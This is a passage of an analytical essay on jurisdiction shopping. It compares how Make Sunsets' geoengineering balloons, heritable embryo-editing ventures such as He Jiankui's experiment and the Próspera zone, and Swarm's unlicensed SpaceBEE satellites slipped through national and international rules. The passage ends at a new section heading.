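On 13 January 2023, Mexico's environment ministry and its science council announced that the country would not allow solar geoengineering experiments. The Spanish text, Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023), presents the measures as a way to prohibit such experiments and, where necessary, stop them. The ministry's version, Semarnat's *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (2023, unofficial translation), cites the precautionary principle and an international moratorium "still in force". That moratorium is most likely the biodiversity convention's decision on geoengineering, which is advisory, like its earlier decision on iron.

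The announcement was a press release, which does not create an offence, although many headlines called it a ban. In later statements, the government treated the binding rule as still to come. In March 2023 the environment ministry told Garrison that it was preparing an official Mexican standard to prohibit the activity, and a spokeswoman said there was no date for it. A second joint statement in April, Conacyt's *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática* (2023), repeated that experiments would not be permitted on national territory. Avila, a senior official in the environment ministry, was franker in his slides, *Geoingenieria Climatica*. He wrote that no international agreement dealt with geoengineering, though treaties on ozone and biodiversity might be stretched to cover it, and that Mexico would need to draw up a national accord on stratospheric aerosols.

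Mexico most likely had full authority over Iseman's launches but no specific rule against them, which is the simplest kind of regulatory gap. An official told C2G, the Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative, that Iseman's company had not requested any permit from the federal, state or municipal governments, but this doesn't establish that any of them had a permit to give. A government with a clear prohibition would normally have cited it, and Mexico began drafting one instead.

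Mexico has probably not enacted the ban it announced. In April 2025, SRM360 reported that no further details of the ban had appeared. That same month, the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote that Make Sunsets was "already banned in Mexico" but had to withdraw the claim, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* (2025). A *Washington Post* count from late 2025, cited in Cohen's *If You Wanted Proof the Climate Cult Is A Bunch of Folks*, listed Mexico among the places where a ban had only been proposed. In December 2026, Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) still described the Mexican measure as announced plans. These writers may all have missed an obscure technical standard, but it would be odd for a government so publicly committed to a ban to enact one quietly.

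Mexico's announcement seems to have worked even without a statute behind it. Make Sunsets had planned more flights for January 2023, apparently from Baja, with up to 500 grams each. In February it instead reported three launches near Reno, Nevada. A company that hopes to sell credits for years has reason to avoid a fight with a national government. But the announcement only moved the balloons across the border. Janos Pasztor, who then directed C2G, told Garrison that a launch could happen "literally next door" with the same effect on the world.

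### What the US reporting law requires

In the United States, the federal Weather Modification Reporting Act applied to the Nevada launches. It requires anyone who sets out to artificially change the composition, behaviour or dynamics of the atmosphere to report the activity beforehand to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and ocean agency. NOAA told Garrison that Make Sunsets had not done so.

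Iseman said he had sought clearance from the Federal Aviation Administration without disclosing that the balloons contained sulfur dioxide. As far as he could tell, no rule required him to disclose it, and the information wasn't relevant to anyone. He was wrong, because another agency had a binding rule about the gas. That agency had no notice of the balloons, and the FAA had not been told what was in them. Nobody checks compliance with the rule before a launch, so a two-person company could easily miss it or ignore it.

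The company later began to comply. NOAA's website carries the company's report of releases from May 2023 to early January 2024, and Iseman told Inside Climate News that he had filed another for 2024. Complying is easy, however, because the act requires a report but not a permit. David Bookbinder, a lawyer at the Environmental Integrity Project, said that "all NOAA can do is get information". An operator who planned to release thousands of tonnes would have to tell NOAA first, but would not need its approval.

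In March 2024, Bookbinder and others petitioned NOAA for new reporting requirements covering US citizens' activities outside the United States and the sale of cooling credits, and for a strategy for regulating future projects. The request about citizens abroad implies that the existing rules did not cover Iseman's launches in Baja, although the United States could have claimed nationality jurisdiction over him. As of April 2025, Bookbinder had heard of no result and doubted there would be one.

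### What the Environmental Protection Agency tried

On 15 April 2025, in a press release with the word "unregulated" in its heading, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it had sent Make Sunsets a demand for information (EPA, 2025). The agency relied on section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which lets it require facilities to describe their operations, and gave the company 30 days to answer. It asked, among other things, at what altitude the balloons released their gas and whether any had burst at ground level. Iseman said one had, on a barbed-wire fence in Mexico. An EPA background page said it was unclear where the launches took place or where the sulfur dioxide came from.

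The Environmental Protection Agency has regulated sulfur dioxide as an air pollutant since 1971, but it does so because people breathe the gas, and the balloons release it 14 or 15 miles up. Tracy Hester, who teaches environmental law at the University of Houston, told SRM360 that the Clean Air Act "doesn't squarely apply" and offers no clear way to regulate the launches. Iseman argued that the agency should first show that his company was measurably affecting air at ground level. He also cited what he described as a federal threshold of 100 tons a year, compared with the 3.1 kilograms his largest balloon had held.

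In the same month, he gave Inside Climate News a different figure, saying that the biggest balloons held under 2 kilograms. Both figures are so far below 100 tons that his legal point holds either way. But the argument only works for small releases, because a company that succeeded in cooling the planet would pass that threshold almost at once.

Another federal statute, the Toxic Substances Control Act, may fit better. It allows the agency to demand test data from companies and to restrict or ban a chemical that poses an unreasonable risk. Donn Viviani, who was suing the agency over greenhouse gases, argued in the discussion Iseman had started that the act already covers geoengineering done for money. He noted that officials had used it in the 1970s against chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. Under the existing law, a regulator would struggle to show unreasonable risk from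 a few kilograms of sulfur dioxide but might well be able to show it for a few thousand tonnes.

Make Sunsets answered the 2025 demand with the help of two former agency lawyers, according to Green Prophet's *Make America cool again, says Make Sunsets*. The agency later said it was examining whether its existing powers allowed it to stop such operations, particularly if they grew. It has also acknowledged that the United States has no federal law specifically on solar geoengineering. By 2 December 2026, Green Prophet had found no public federal order shutting the company down. Make Sunsets was still selling credits and had about $527,000 in the bank, which it estimated would last 13 months. The lack of an order does not mean the agency approved of the operations, and it may have decided that so small a company was not worth a lawsuit it could lose.

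### State bans and a company in an RV

Some states have gone further than the federal government. In April 2025, only Tennessee had a ban. By late 2025, Louisiana and Florida also had bans, and legislators had proposed them in 34 other states, according to the *Washington Post* count.

David Keith, a Harvard physicist who has long studied solar geoengineering, had told Garrison that a ban like Mexico's was unenforceable because "every commercial flight" puts sulfur in the stratosphere. Florida's statute avoids this problem by making it a felony to release a substance into the atmosphere within the state's borders for the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, climate or the intensity of sunlight. Someone who releases two grams of sulfur dioxide to cool the Earth therefore commits an offence, even though an airliner that emits six kilograms on its way to New York does not. Purpose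 is usually the hard part to prove under such a law. Prosecutors could easily prove it against a company that sells cooling credits on its website, but would find it much harder against one that did not publicize its aims.

State borders are a more serious limit on the bans. Make Sunsets launches in California and Nevada, which are not among the three states with bans. Accounts also disagree about where the company is based. The official who spoke to C2G called it a Boston company, Green Prophet placed it in South Dakota, and most other accounts say California. Iseman says its main office is an RV. If Nevada banned the launches, he could drive to another state the same day, and the sulfur would spread over Florida as much as before.

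### Harvard's balloon in Sweden

By contrast, SCoPEx, a better-known project, met opposition abroad. The Harvard-led experiment by Keith and Frank Keutsch was meant to spray a small amount of calcium carbonate dust into the stratosphere and study how it behaved. The team planned a test flight from northern Sweden in 2021, but the Saami, the Indigenous people of the region, objected. They accused the researchers of lacking respect for "Mother Earth", and Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that they also thought the scheme would do nothing about the causes of climate change.

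Garrison writes that the Swedish government grounded the study. More precisely, the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company due to launch the balloon, called off the flight, which would only have tested equipment. The project failed because the researchers needed a partner, and that partner had to stay on good terms with its neighbours, not because Swedish law forbade the flight. By going to Sweden, Harvard gave a say to the Saami and the launch company, neither of which would have had an obvious part in a flight over the American desert.

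Openness and dependence on a host seem to matter at least as much as location abroad in whether an experiment gets stopped. In 2024 residents of Alameda, California, complained that nobody had consulted them about an experiment that sprayed sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier, and it too shut down quickly. Iseman announced nothing before his first launch and didn't need a host's facilities, so the people who might have objected learned about it eight months later.

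### Stardust Solutions

Stardust Solutions is a more serious commercial prospect than Make Sunsets. Three physicists, two of whom had worked for the Israeli government, founded it in 2023, and it has raised $75 million. According to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), it is registered in Delaware and headquartered outside Tel Aviv, though it says it has no affiliation with the Israeli state. It is developing its own reflective particles and a system to spread them from aircraft, and hopes to sell the technology to governments.

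With two national connections, Stardust might seem to face two sets of rules. In practice the site of an outdoor test would matter more than either address:

- Over the United States, the company would have to report to NOAA in advance and keep out of the airspace of states with bans.
- Over Israel, Israeli law would govern the flight. The United States could regulate Stardust as a Delaware company, but its reporting law does not appear to follow American companies abroad.
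- Over the high seas, the state that registered the aircraft would have the clearest authority, much as a flag state does over a ship.

Which rules apply also depends on the particle released. The Environmental Protection Agency approached Make Sunsets through its sulfur dioxide rules, which would not cover a company that releases something else, though the agency also regulates fine particles in general. The reporting law and Florida's ban depend on the operator's purpose, so they would also cover other particles.

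Stardust's choice of governments as customers could make much of this irrelevant. A government that hired the company would control the law on its own territory and could permit the flights. Neighbouring countries would receive the particles without having been asked, and would have about as little binding international law to invoke as Mexico did in 2023.

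## How did work on human embryos find permissive clinics?

A doctor can divide work on a human embryo between countries. A laboratory in one country makes the embryo, a courier carries it frozen across a border, and a clinic in the second country places it in the patient's womb. Any state where one of these steps takes place can claim jurisdiction if it has a rule covering that step.

The child bears most of the risk and cannot consent to it. Later generations may share the risk, because a change to an embryo's DNA usually reaches the cells that become eggs or sperm. Scientists call such changes heritable or germline modifications. Most scientists think it is too early to make babies from gene-edited embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

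### An embryo made in New York and transferred in Mexico

In September 2016, *New Scientist* reported that John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, had helped a Jordanian couple have a boy through mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria supply most of a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. The mother carried a mutation that causes Leigh syndrome, a usually fatal disorder of the nervous system, and had lost two children to the disorder.

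Zhang's team took the nuclear DNA out of the mother's egg and put it into a donor's egg that had lost its own. They then fertilized that egg with the father's sperm. The embryo had its parents' nuclear DNA and nearly all its mitochondria from the donor. The method edits no genes, but a girl born this way would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children. (Men hardly ever pass theirs on.)

The first reports placed the treatment in Mexico, where, Zhang told the magazine, "there are no rules". But in a 2017 scientific paper, he and his colleagues reported that they had made the embryo in New York and sent it to an affiliated clinic in Mexico, which transferred it to the mother.

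Zhang himself brought up the absence of rules, which is unusually direct evidence of jurisdiction shopping. Luke Iseman could at least point to his land and camper in Baja California. The division of the work also suggests jurisdiction shopping. The New York laboratory could make the embryo, which was the difficult part. Transferring an embryo is routine in any fertility clinic, so there was no obvious technical reason to move that step abroad.

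Zhang may have been wrong about Mexico, though. The legal scholars César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano argued in 2017 that a Mexican health regulation allowed research on assisted reproduction only to solve infertility that doctors could not treat another way. This mother could conceive. If the scholars are right, the regulation prohibited the procedure, but nobody checked for compliance beforehand.

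### The regulator that may not read the application

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already claimed authority over such procedures. In 2001 it told fertility clinics that they needed its permission to treat patients with eggs or embryos containing a third person's genetic material. Congress has made that permission impossible to get since December 2015 by attaching a rider, a condition on how an agency may spend its money, to the annual budget law. The rider bars the FDA from accepting applications for research that deliberately creates or modifies a human embryo to include a heritable change, and the agency must treat any such application as if it had never arrived.

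The rider, often called a ban on gene-edited babies, has that effect only in combination with another law. Companies need the agency's permission before they test new medicines or techniques on people, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by Jewish World Review. Since the agency cannot consider a request to create gene-edited babies, no such trial can lawfully begin. According to the same report, there is no outright ban on editing reproductive cells in a laboratory with private money. A company can therefore do years of embryo research in California or New York without breaking this rule, as long as it doesn't start a pregnancy.

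Congress also has to renew the rider with the budget. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill for the 2027 fiscal year, *H. R. 8646*, includes it as Section 734, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*. If Congress let the rider lapse, a trial would still need the agency's permission, but the agency could consider giving it.

The rider can't have been the reason Zhang went to Mexico. The boy was born in April 2016, so the clinic must have transferred the embryo in the summer of 2015, months before the rider became law. Zhang could still have applied then, and the agency could have approved the plan, rejected it or asked for more animal data. He seems to have avoided a slow review with an uncertain result. Doctors who wanted to follow him after 2015 had a stronger reason to leave, because they could not get a review at all.

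Because of the rider, the agency had refused Zhang's request for a meeting about a possible trial, but his company, Darwin Life, was still advertising the procedure. In August 2017 the agency wrote to tell him that such research could not legally go ahead in the United States. It also raised the part of the 2015 procedure done in New York, although the pregnancy had begun in Mexico. The agency thus relied on a partial link to American territory, as the prosecutors in the FIFA case had, but the letter imposed no fine.

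The agency would have far fewer grounds to act against a doctor who performed every step abroad, as the Nadiya clinic in Kyiv did. Its director, Valery Zukin, used a related technique to treat infertility, moving the nuclear DNA after fertilization instead of before it, and the first child was born in January 2017. Ukraine had no specific law against the procedure. The clinic went on to treat women from other countries, and Zukin and Zhang set up a joint venture to market the procedure. The US rider restricts what an agency may do with its budget and puts no duty on patients, so an American woman who travelled to Kyiv for the treatment did not violate it.

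### How He Jiankui passed four checks

He Jiankui edited human embryos without leaving China, where he was a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A third child followed from another pregnancy. He had tried to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. In each couple he recruited, the father had HIV.

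The medical case for editing the embryos was very weak. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making sense of it all* that doctors can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilization, which the scientist's team also did. Neither twin ended up with the deletion the scientist wanted.

In the Hastings Center essay *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, the sociologist Joy Zhang and the bioethicist Ruipeng Lei write that He Jiankui got past four institutions. Investigators and journalists have described how he dealt with his university, the hospital named on his ethics approval, the national trial registry and the fertility services that treated the couples.

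He Jiankui's university should have been the first to notice. In his application to the trial registry, he named it as an organiser of the trial and as the source of funds. After the news broke, the university denied any knowledge or involvement, according to the Chinese news organisation Caixin's report in Sixth Tone, *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*. The denial may be true, but the university had a strong motive to make it. According to Chen and colleagues, he also owned six companies and had large shareholdings in seven. Joy Zhang and Lei argue that the state had pushed academics into business for years without building any oversight for their ventures, and that Chinese institutions often had little idea what other institutions were doing.

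Shenzhen's HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital, which was named on the registry application, also denied involvement. Investigators from Guangdong province concluded that the scientist had used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. According to the Hastings Center essay, he also used one hospital's ethics review for work he did in another. If so, staff at the second hospital would have seen an approval that looked genuine. Calling the first hospital might have exposed the misuse, but apparently nobody was required to check.

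Sources disagree about the trial's registration. Chen and colleagues, relying on the scientist's documents, say that he registered the trial on 8 November 2018. Caixin found that the registry told him the same day that his application did not meet its requirements, and that by 28 November he had still not answered its questions about ethics review, consent and funding. Both accounts could be true if the registry displayed applications it had not accepted. The essay's claim that no authority reviewed the record is harder to reconcile with Caixin's account, since someone at the registry had evidently read it and raised objections.

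The objection came too late to matter. The registry's staff wanted trials registered before the first participant joined, but the scientist said the work had begun in March 2017 and the twins had been born in early November. The staff listed his trial as suspended at the end of that month, but they had no power over a fertility clinic.

Chinese regulations barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, and the clinic screened for it with a blood test, so the team sent healthy people to give blood in place of the couples. According to the investigators, the scientist then had individual practitioners edit the embryos and implant them.

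The forged approval and substituted blood samples show that China had written rules and people whose job was to apply them, because neither deception would have been needed if no one was going to check. A stricter prohibition would not have exposed either one, since the staff would have accepted the same papers and samples. Routine administrative checks might have, such as direct contact between ethics committees or an identity check when a patient gives blood. The weakness of Chinese law instead affected how much the scientist stood to lose if someone caught him.

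### A prohibition with hardly any penalty

The Guangdong investigators said that China had banned the editing of embryos for reproduction. Chen and colleagues give a more qualified account. In 2003 the science and health ministries issued guidelines that ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo in a woman and research on any embryo more than 14 days after its creation. The scientist clearly breached the first rule, but the guidelines were not binding. China's other documents on gene therapy and assisted reproduction either lacked legal force or had no ethical content. Caixin reported three weeks after the announcement that the punishment for breaking the relevant rules was unclear.

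In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two collaborators of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). The offence depended on none of the three having a medical qualification. The court also said they had deliberately violated regulations on research and medical management and had rashly applied gene editing to human reproduction. Lei and Qiu (2020), in *Chinese Bioethicists*, argue that these further acts broke administrative rules and ethical norms but no civil or criminal law. They suspect the court was trying to fill a gap in the law, and praise it for doing so.

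Their relief is understandable, but a conviction on this basis is a poor warning to the next scientist. If a qualified fertility doctor had led the same project, prosecutors would have found the charge much harder to prove. They could have pursued the forged papers, but the edit itself would still have breached only non-binding guidelines.

There is little sign that He Jiankui chose China for these weaknesses. It was his home, and it offered him money and status. Chen and colleagues describe generous support from central and local government and a place in a national programme for top scientists. Renzong Qiu, who wrote the 2020 article with Lei, raised the possibility of "ethics dumping", in which researchers from stricter countries take part in dubious work in laxer ones. The investigators said that the team included foreign personnel, so the suggestion has some basis. But it would apply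 to them rather than to He, and nothing in the official findings suggests that they brought the project to China.

### What China has covered since

In March 2021, China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a human or an animal. The penalty is up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious, and up to seven if they are especially serious. The law applies whether or not the person is a doctor. It does not cover editing an embryo in a laboratory if nobody implants it.

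China's criminal code, including the new offence, applies to its citizens abroad, although prosecutors may overlook offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. A Chinese scientist who repeated the 2018 experiment in a permissive country could therefore face trial on returning home, whereas the American rider does not restrict what Americans do abroad. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur and the former partner of the scientist who ran the 2018 experiment, said in 2025 that the Chinese authorities would not let him leave the country.

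New rules on ethics review followed in 2023. The earlier rules had covered conventional research on human subjects, and the new ones add embryos, fertilized eggs, cells and health data, with special caution for heritable editing. They penalise anyone who fabricates an ethics review or uses one hospital's review for work in another, which looks like a direct response to the 2018 case. Researchers must also record their projects in a national database, though BioNews notes that this does not mean anyone has assessed or approved them.

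Whether the 2023 rules cover privately funded research is disputed. In Times Higher Education's *China ‘must close gene editing loopholes’* (2023), Joy Zhang said that for research funded by industry, philanthropists or crowdfunding "there's no provision on what they can or can't do". Her essay with Lei is more cautious. They explain that the rules bind hospitals, universities and institutes that collaborate with business, but complain that the rules do not directly address private research. Together, these statements suggest that the rules cover a company working with a university hospital but may not cover one working alone.

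This gap matters less for gene-edited babies than for laboratory work and experimental treatments of people already born. A company working alone still needs someone to implant the embryo, and that person commits a crime whoever pays. After his release, He Jiankui began promoting a privately funded gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and started talking to patients and investors. A State Council regulation on new biomedical techniques, in force since May 2026, should narrow the gap because it covers clinical research by companies as well as hospitals.

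### Companies in search of a country

In 2025 several American startups announced or began work on editing embryos. According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, US law left them two options: try to get Congress to drop the rider, or offer their services in a country with looser laws.

Such countries are scarce, but some probably exist. Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* reports that nearly all countries with a policy on heritable editing prohibit it, and that a European treaty prohibits it in the countries that are party to it. The Center campaigns against heritable editing, but it is careful to count only countries that have a policy, and a company looking for a site will be more interested in countries without one.

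Preventive, based in San Francisco, is the best funded of the startups. The gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington founded it in 2025, and it raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025), in the *Wall Street Journal*, described a secretive project to produce a child from an edited embryo. The company had been looking for places "where embryo editing is allowed", according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned in the US*.

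In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, Long said Preventive was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. When the presenter asked how the work would be split between a foreign site and clients in the United States, Long said the reporters had been unable to find out.

Executives had reportedly said in private that they had identified a couple interested in taking part. Harrington called that inaccurate and said there would be no baby until research had shown the method to be safe. In Long's account, he did not dispute the search for a country. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Preventive looked abroad, but only weak evidence that it settled on the Emirates.

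It is also unclear what "legal" means here. If Emirati officials have a procedure for authorising embryo editing, Preventive would need their approval, much as Harvard's balloon team needed Sweden's. If no Emirati rule covers the subject, the company could go ahead until one was written. In either case, it could keep its research in San Francisco and move only the treatment. If both the editing and the transfer took place in the Emirates, the company would avoid Zhang's legal mistake of making the embryo in New York, because no step that requires the FDA's permission would happen in the United States.

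Manhattan Genomics, which Tie founded in New York with the biologist Eriona Hysolli, broke up partly over location and stopped work at the end of 2025. Hysolli told WIRED, in *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, that she and Tie had fundamental disagreements over a Cayman Islands company of the same name, which Tie governed separately. She said the Cayman company had confused the firm's "open and transparent mission". 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting, describes the quarrel as being about where the business would operate.

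Registering a company in the Cayman Islands is weak evidence of jurisdiction shopping by itself, because investors often use the islands for tax reasons and a firm can incorporate without doing any embryo work there. The case is stronger if the founders were also arguing about where to do the work, but Tie has attributed the split to a conflict between co-founders and called the Cayman company a matter of corporate governance.

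Her next company, Origin Genomics, is trying to change US rules. In its New York laboratory, scientists extract stem cells from donated embryos and test which gene editors correct a disease-causing mutation. Tie told NPR that she hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift the rider. Origin also intends to offer mitochondrial replacement, the method Zhang used, if new federal or state legislation authorises it.

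Tie has also pointed to the "Right to Try" laws that several states have passed to give patients access to treatments the FDA has not approved. The Center for Genetics and Society regards this as an attempt to evade the federal prohibition. Origin would be jurisdiction shopping inside one country, looking for the most permissive state. This probably wouldn't work soon, because such laws generally apply only to treatments that have passed a first phase of human trials. The rider rules out that trial in the United States, so the company might still need to start at a foreign clinic.

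Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, had the most definite foreign plan. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that it planned to begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, though it was unclear whether the timetable applied to editing embryos or to its earlier work on adults. Its co-founder, Chase Denecke, had written in 2024 that a venture capitalist had flown him to Honduras. He later said that the first customers might be couples who travelled to countries with loose rules on fertility treatment. R. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, says of such travel that she is "very concerned about genome-editing tourism".

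Bootstrap Bio never ran the trial. It closed in late 2025 because, Denecke said, he could not interest enough investors. Strict laws could have contributed by deterring investors, even though the company could escape them, since the *Financial Times* also reports Hysolli as saying that regulatory uncertainty may put investors off. But few investors understood the technology, which could also explain their reluctance, and Preventive raised $30 million under the same laws. Fyodor Urnov, a Berkeley geneticist who strongly opposes these companies, concluded with regret that nobody can stop them.

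Regulators may find it easier to control a company that already has customers. Nucleus Genomics sells embryo screening for $9,999 through more than 165 clinics worldwide, pays for germline editing research at Columbia University and hopes to sell editing eventually. If it opened an editing clinic in a permissive country, regulators elsewhere could threaten its screening business.

### Próspera's menu of regulators

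Honduras attracts biotech companies largely because of Próspera, a privately run zone on the island of Roatán. A 2013 Honduran law allowed special zones, known by the Spanish abbreviation ZEDE, to write most of their own civil and commercial rules. A firm in a regulated industry in Próspera can adopt the rules of one of several dozen approved countries, draft its own rules for the zone's authorities to approve, or operate under general common-law principles and rely on liability insurance for much of the oversight that inspectors provide elsewhere.

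A firm usually has to find a country whose rules suit its project, but in Próspera it can choose the rules after it arrives. It might adopt another country's strict rules, but that would not bring that country's inspectors to Roatán. If it writes its own, the officials who approve them work for a zone that needs tenants. According to Fattorini's *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging* (2025), the organisation behind Próspera advertises its "flexible" regulation to attract more tenants.

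Two gene-therapy companies have accepted the offer. Minicircle, based in Austin, Texas, set up a clinical site in the zone in 2021 and runs trials there under what Just Tech's *This Biohacking Company Is Using a Crypto City* calls bespoke regulation. Unlimited Bio incorporated there in 2024, and its chief executive told Fattorini that the lax rules help the company pursue its goals. Both companies aim to slow ageing in people already born, so their presence shows that the zone attracts gene therapy but doesn't show that it would accept embryo editing. Honduran criminal law still applies in the zone, so a criminal ban on implanting edited embryos would bind a clinic there whichever rules it had chosen.

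The zone's legal basis is in serious doubt. The Honduran Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022, and the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional in September 2024. Próspera's developer says that stability guarantees and investment treaties protect its rights for decades, and has brought an arbitration claim against Honduras for nearly $11 billion. Próspera kept operating, and Fattorini found both gene-therapy companies still in the zone in December 2025, more than a year after the ruling.

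An embryo-editing company that settled there would take a considerable risk. A Honduran court might decide that the authority that approved its rules had never lawfully existed, and the approval would then protect neither the company nor its doctors. Arbitrators could award the developer money for its losses, but that would not make a clinic's permit valid. The parents would probably be home by then with a child who needed medical follow-up for decades.

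## How did satellites refused a US licence fly on an Indian rocket?

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, asked the US government for permission to put four small satellites into orbit. The government refused, but the satellites went up on an Indian rocket a month later.

Swarm planned a network of at least 100 satellites that would pass short messages to and from phones and sensors in places with no other connection. The first four, called SpaceBEEs, were each 10 centimetres square and 2.8 centimetres high, according to Nextgov's *Launching Rogue Satellites Into Space Was a ‘Mistake’* (2018). At orbital speed an object that size can wreck a much larger satellite, so other operators need to know where it is.

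### From application to launch

In April 2017 Swarm applied for an experimental licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses private American satellites because they use radio. Swarm hoped to launch that September, but Quartz reports that an Indian rocket of the type it planned to use failed in August, delaying its flight until 2018.

Swarm had hired Spaceflight, a Seattle launch broker that buys room on rockets, sells it to the owners of small satellites and arranges their installation. According to Quartz, the SpaceBEEs would normally have reached India about a month before launch. The FCC refused the licence around the same time.

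On 12 December the FCC dismissed the application. According to SpaceNews, Anthony Serafini, who ran its experimental licensing branch, wrote that the satellites were too small to track reliably and that other operators would find it harder to avoid them. Swarm had added radar reflectors to make the satellites easier to detect, but the US military's tracking network had no radar on the frequencies the reflectors worked on, as The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018) points out.

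On 8 January 2018 Swarm applied for a licence for a second set of satellites, which were larger than the first. The original four were launched on 12 January. The FCC, unaware of the launch, approved the second set in February, according to Flick, Cohen and Kessler (2019), in *FCC Enforcement Monitor*. Amateur satellite trackers found out sooner than the FCC. The Indian space agency's launch brochure gave the owner of the SpaceBEEs only as "USA", but a German hobbyist recognised the picture from Swarm's regulatory filings.

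On 7 March the FCC set aside its February approval because of the "apparent unauthorized launch", Serafini (2018) told Swarm in an email, *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*. The company admitted the launch only after the commission had discovered it, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018).

### A launch already booked

Swarm almost certainly didn't choose India for lax rules. Its April 2017 application named India's Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle eight months before the refusal, and a company trying to evade a regulator would be unlikely to disclose its rocket. The rocket was also an ordinary choice for an American customer. It had carried more than 100 satellites on a single flight in 2017, and more than half of the 237 foreign satellites it had launched by early 2018 came from the United States, according to The Hindu.

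Swarm needed the FCC's permission even to launch from India. *Trespassing on the Final Frontier* (Braun and Sims, 2018) explains that once a satellite separates from its rocket, it has to follow the policies of its country of origin or registration, wherever it was launched. Some experts initially wondered whether another government had quietly authorised the satellites, but neither Swarm nor the Indian launch company claimed that.

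Swarm broke US law by launching without authorisation. *How Satellite Startup Swarm Returned to Space After an Illicit Launch* (Pressman, 2018) reports that, in its defence, the company told the FCC its lawyers had advised that it might be able to get authorisation after the launch. Sara Spangelo, Swarm's chief executive, said in the Nextgov interview that other companies had received approval that way. The FCC's spokesman said he would try to verify this, but had not replied by publication.

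The refusal also came in mid-December, when the SpaceBEEs may already have been in India, perhaps packed into the device that would eject them. Braun and Sims note that a company in this position risks a delay or a financial penalty if it takes its satellites off the rocket. They also think it unclear whether Swarm knew that its satellites' size could lead to a refusal, because neither the FCC's debris rules nor the government's guidelines mentioned whether a satellite could be tracked. These are fair complaints about the regulator, but Swarm had a month to tell Spaceflight about the refusal, and Spaceflight later said it would not have arranged the flight if it had known.

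Launching from India let the SpaceBEEs avoid a licence check they would probably have faced in Florida, though Swarm doesn't seem to have planned this. The FCC's *Interagency Review Process of Satellites Prior to Launch* describes how US agencies check whether satellites have the licences they need before a launch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews payloads when it licenses a launch. Its licensing covers launches from American soil and launches by American companies elsewhere. An Indian state rocket launched from India needs no American launch licence, so the FAA doesn't review its payloads.

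### Which state was responsible?

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which both India and the United States have joined, makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. It also requires the "appropriate" state to authorise and continuously supervise those activities. The treaty doesn't define "appropriate", but the United States was the obvious candidate for a company that was based in California and had applied for an American licence.

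The treaty is a much stronger starting point than the resolutions on ocean fertilization because it is binding and puts a duty on the company's home state wherever the rocket takes off. But each state decides how to carry out that duty, and the United States did so for satellites like Swarm's largely through the Communications Act, which prohibits operating a radio station without the FCC's permission. The FCC reviews a satellite's plan for avoiding debris as part of the same application. The arrangement rests on the assumption that nobody will bother to launch a satellite without a radio licence, because it would be useless.

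Braun and Sims found two weaknesses in that assumption. Some satellites need no radio, such as an art project or a target for calibrating telescopes. Their owners had no reason to apply to the FCC, so nobody would review the risk of debris. A company that was refused a licence could also launch its satellite anyway and never switch it on, which Braun and Sims thought would technically violate no policy.

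The second point looks doubtful after the Swarm case. Flick and colleagues cite an FCC rule that requires a company to get authorisation before deploying a satellite, as well as before operating one. The FCC listed that rule in its order, and Swarm admitted unauthorised deployment separately from its radio use. The gap Braun and Sims described is more plausible for a satellite with no radio.

Separately, Article VII and the Liability Convention of 1972 make the "launching state" liable for damage, and a launch can have several launching states. A state qualifies if it launches an object, procures its launch, or has its territory or facilities used for the launch. India was plainly a launching state. The United States may have been one too, although lawyers disagree about whether a private company's purchase of a launch means its government "procured" it.

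A launching state has to pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. It has to pay for a collision in orbit, the danger the FCC had in mind, only if the damage was due to its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. If a SpaceBEE had destroyed another country's satellite, that country might have argued that India was at fault for launching without asking to see a licence. India therefore had only a rather weak financial reason to check, since a collision was unlikely and fault would be hard to prove.

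### Two contracts and no licence check

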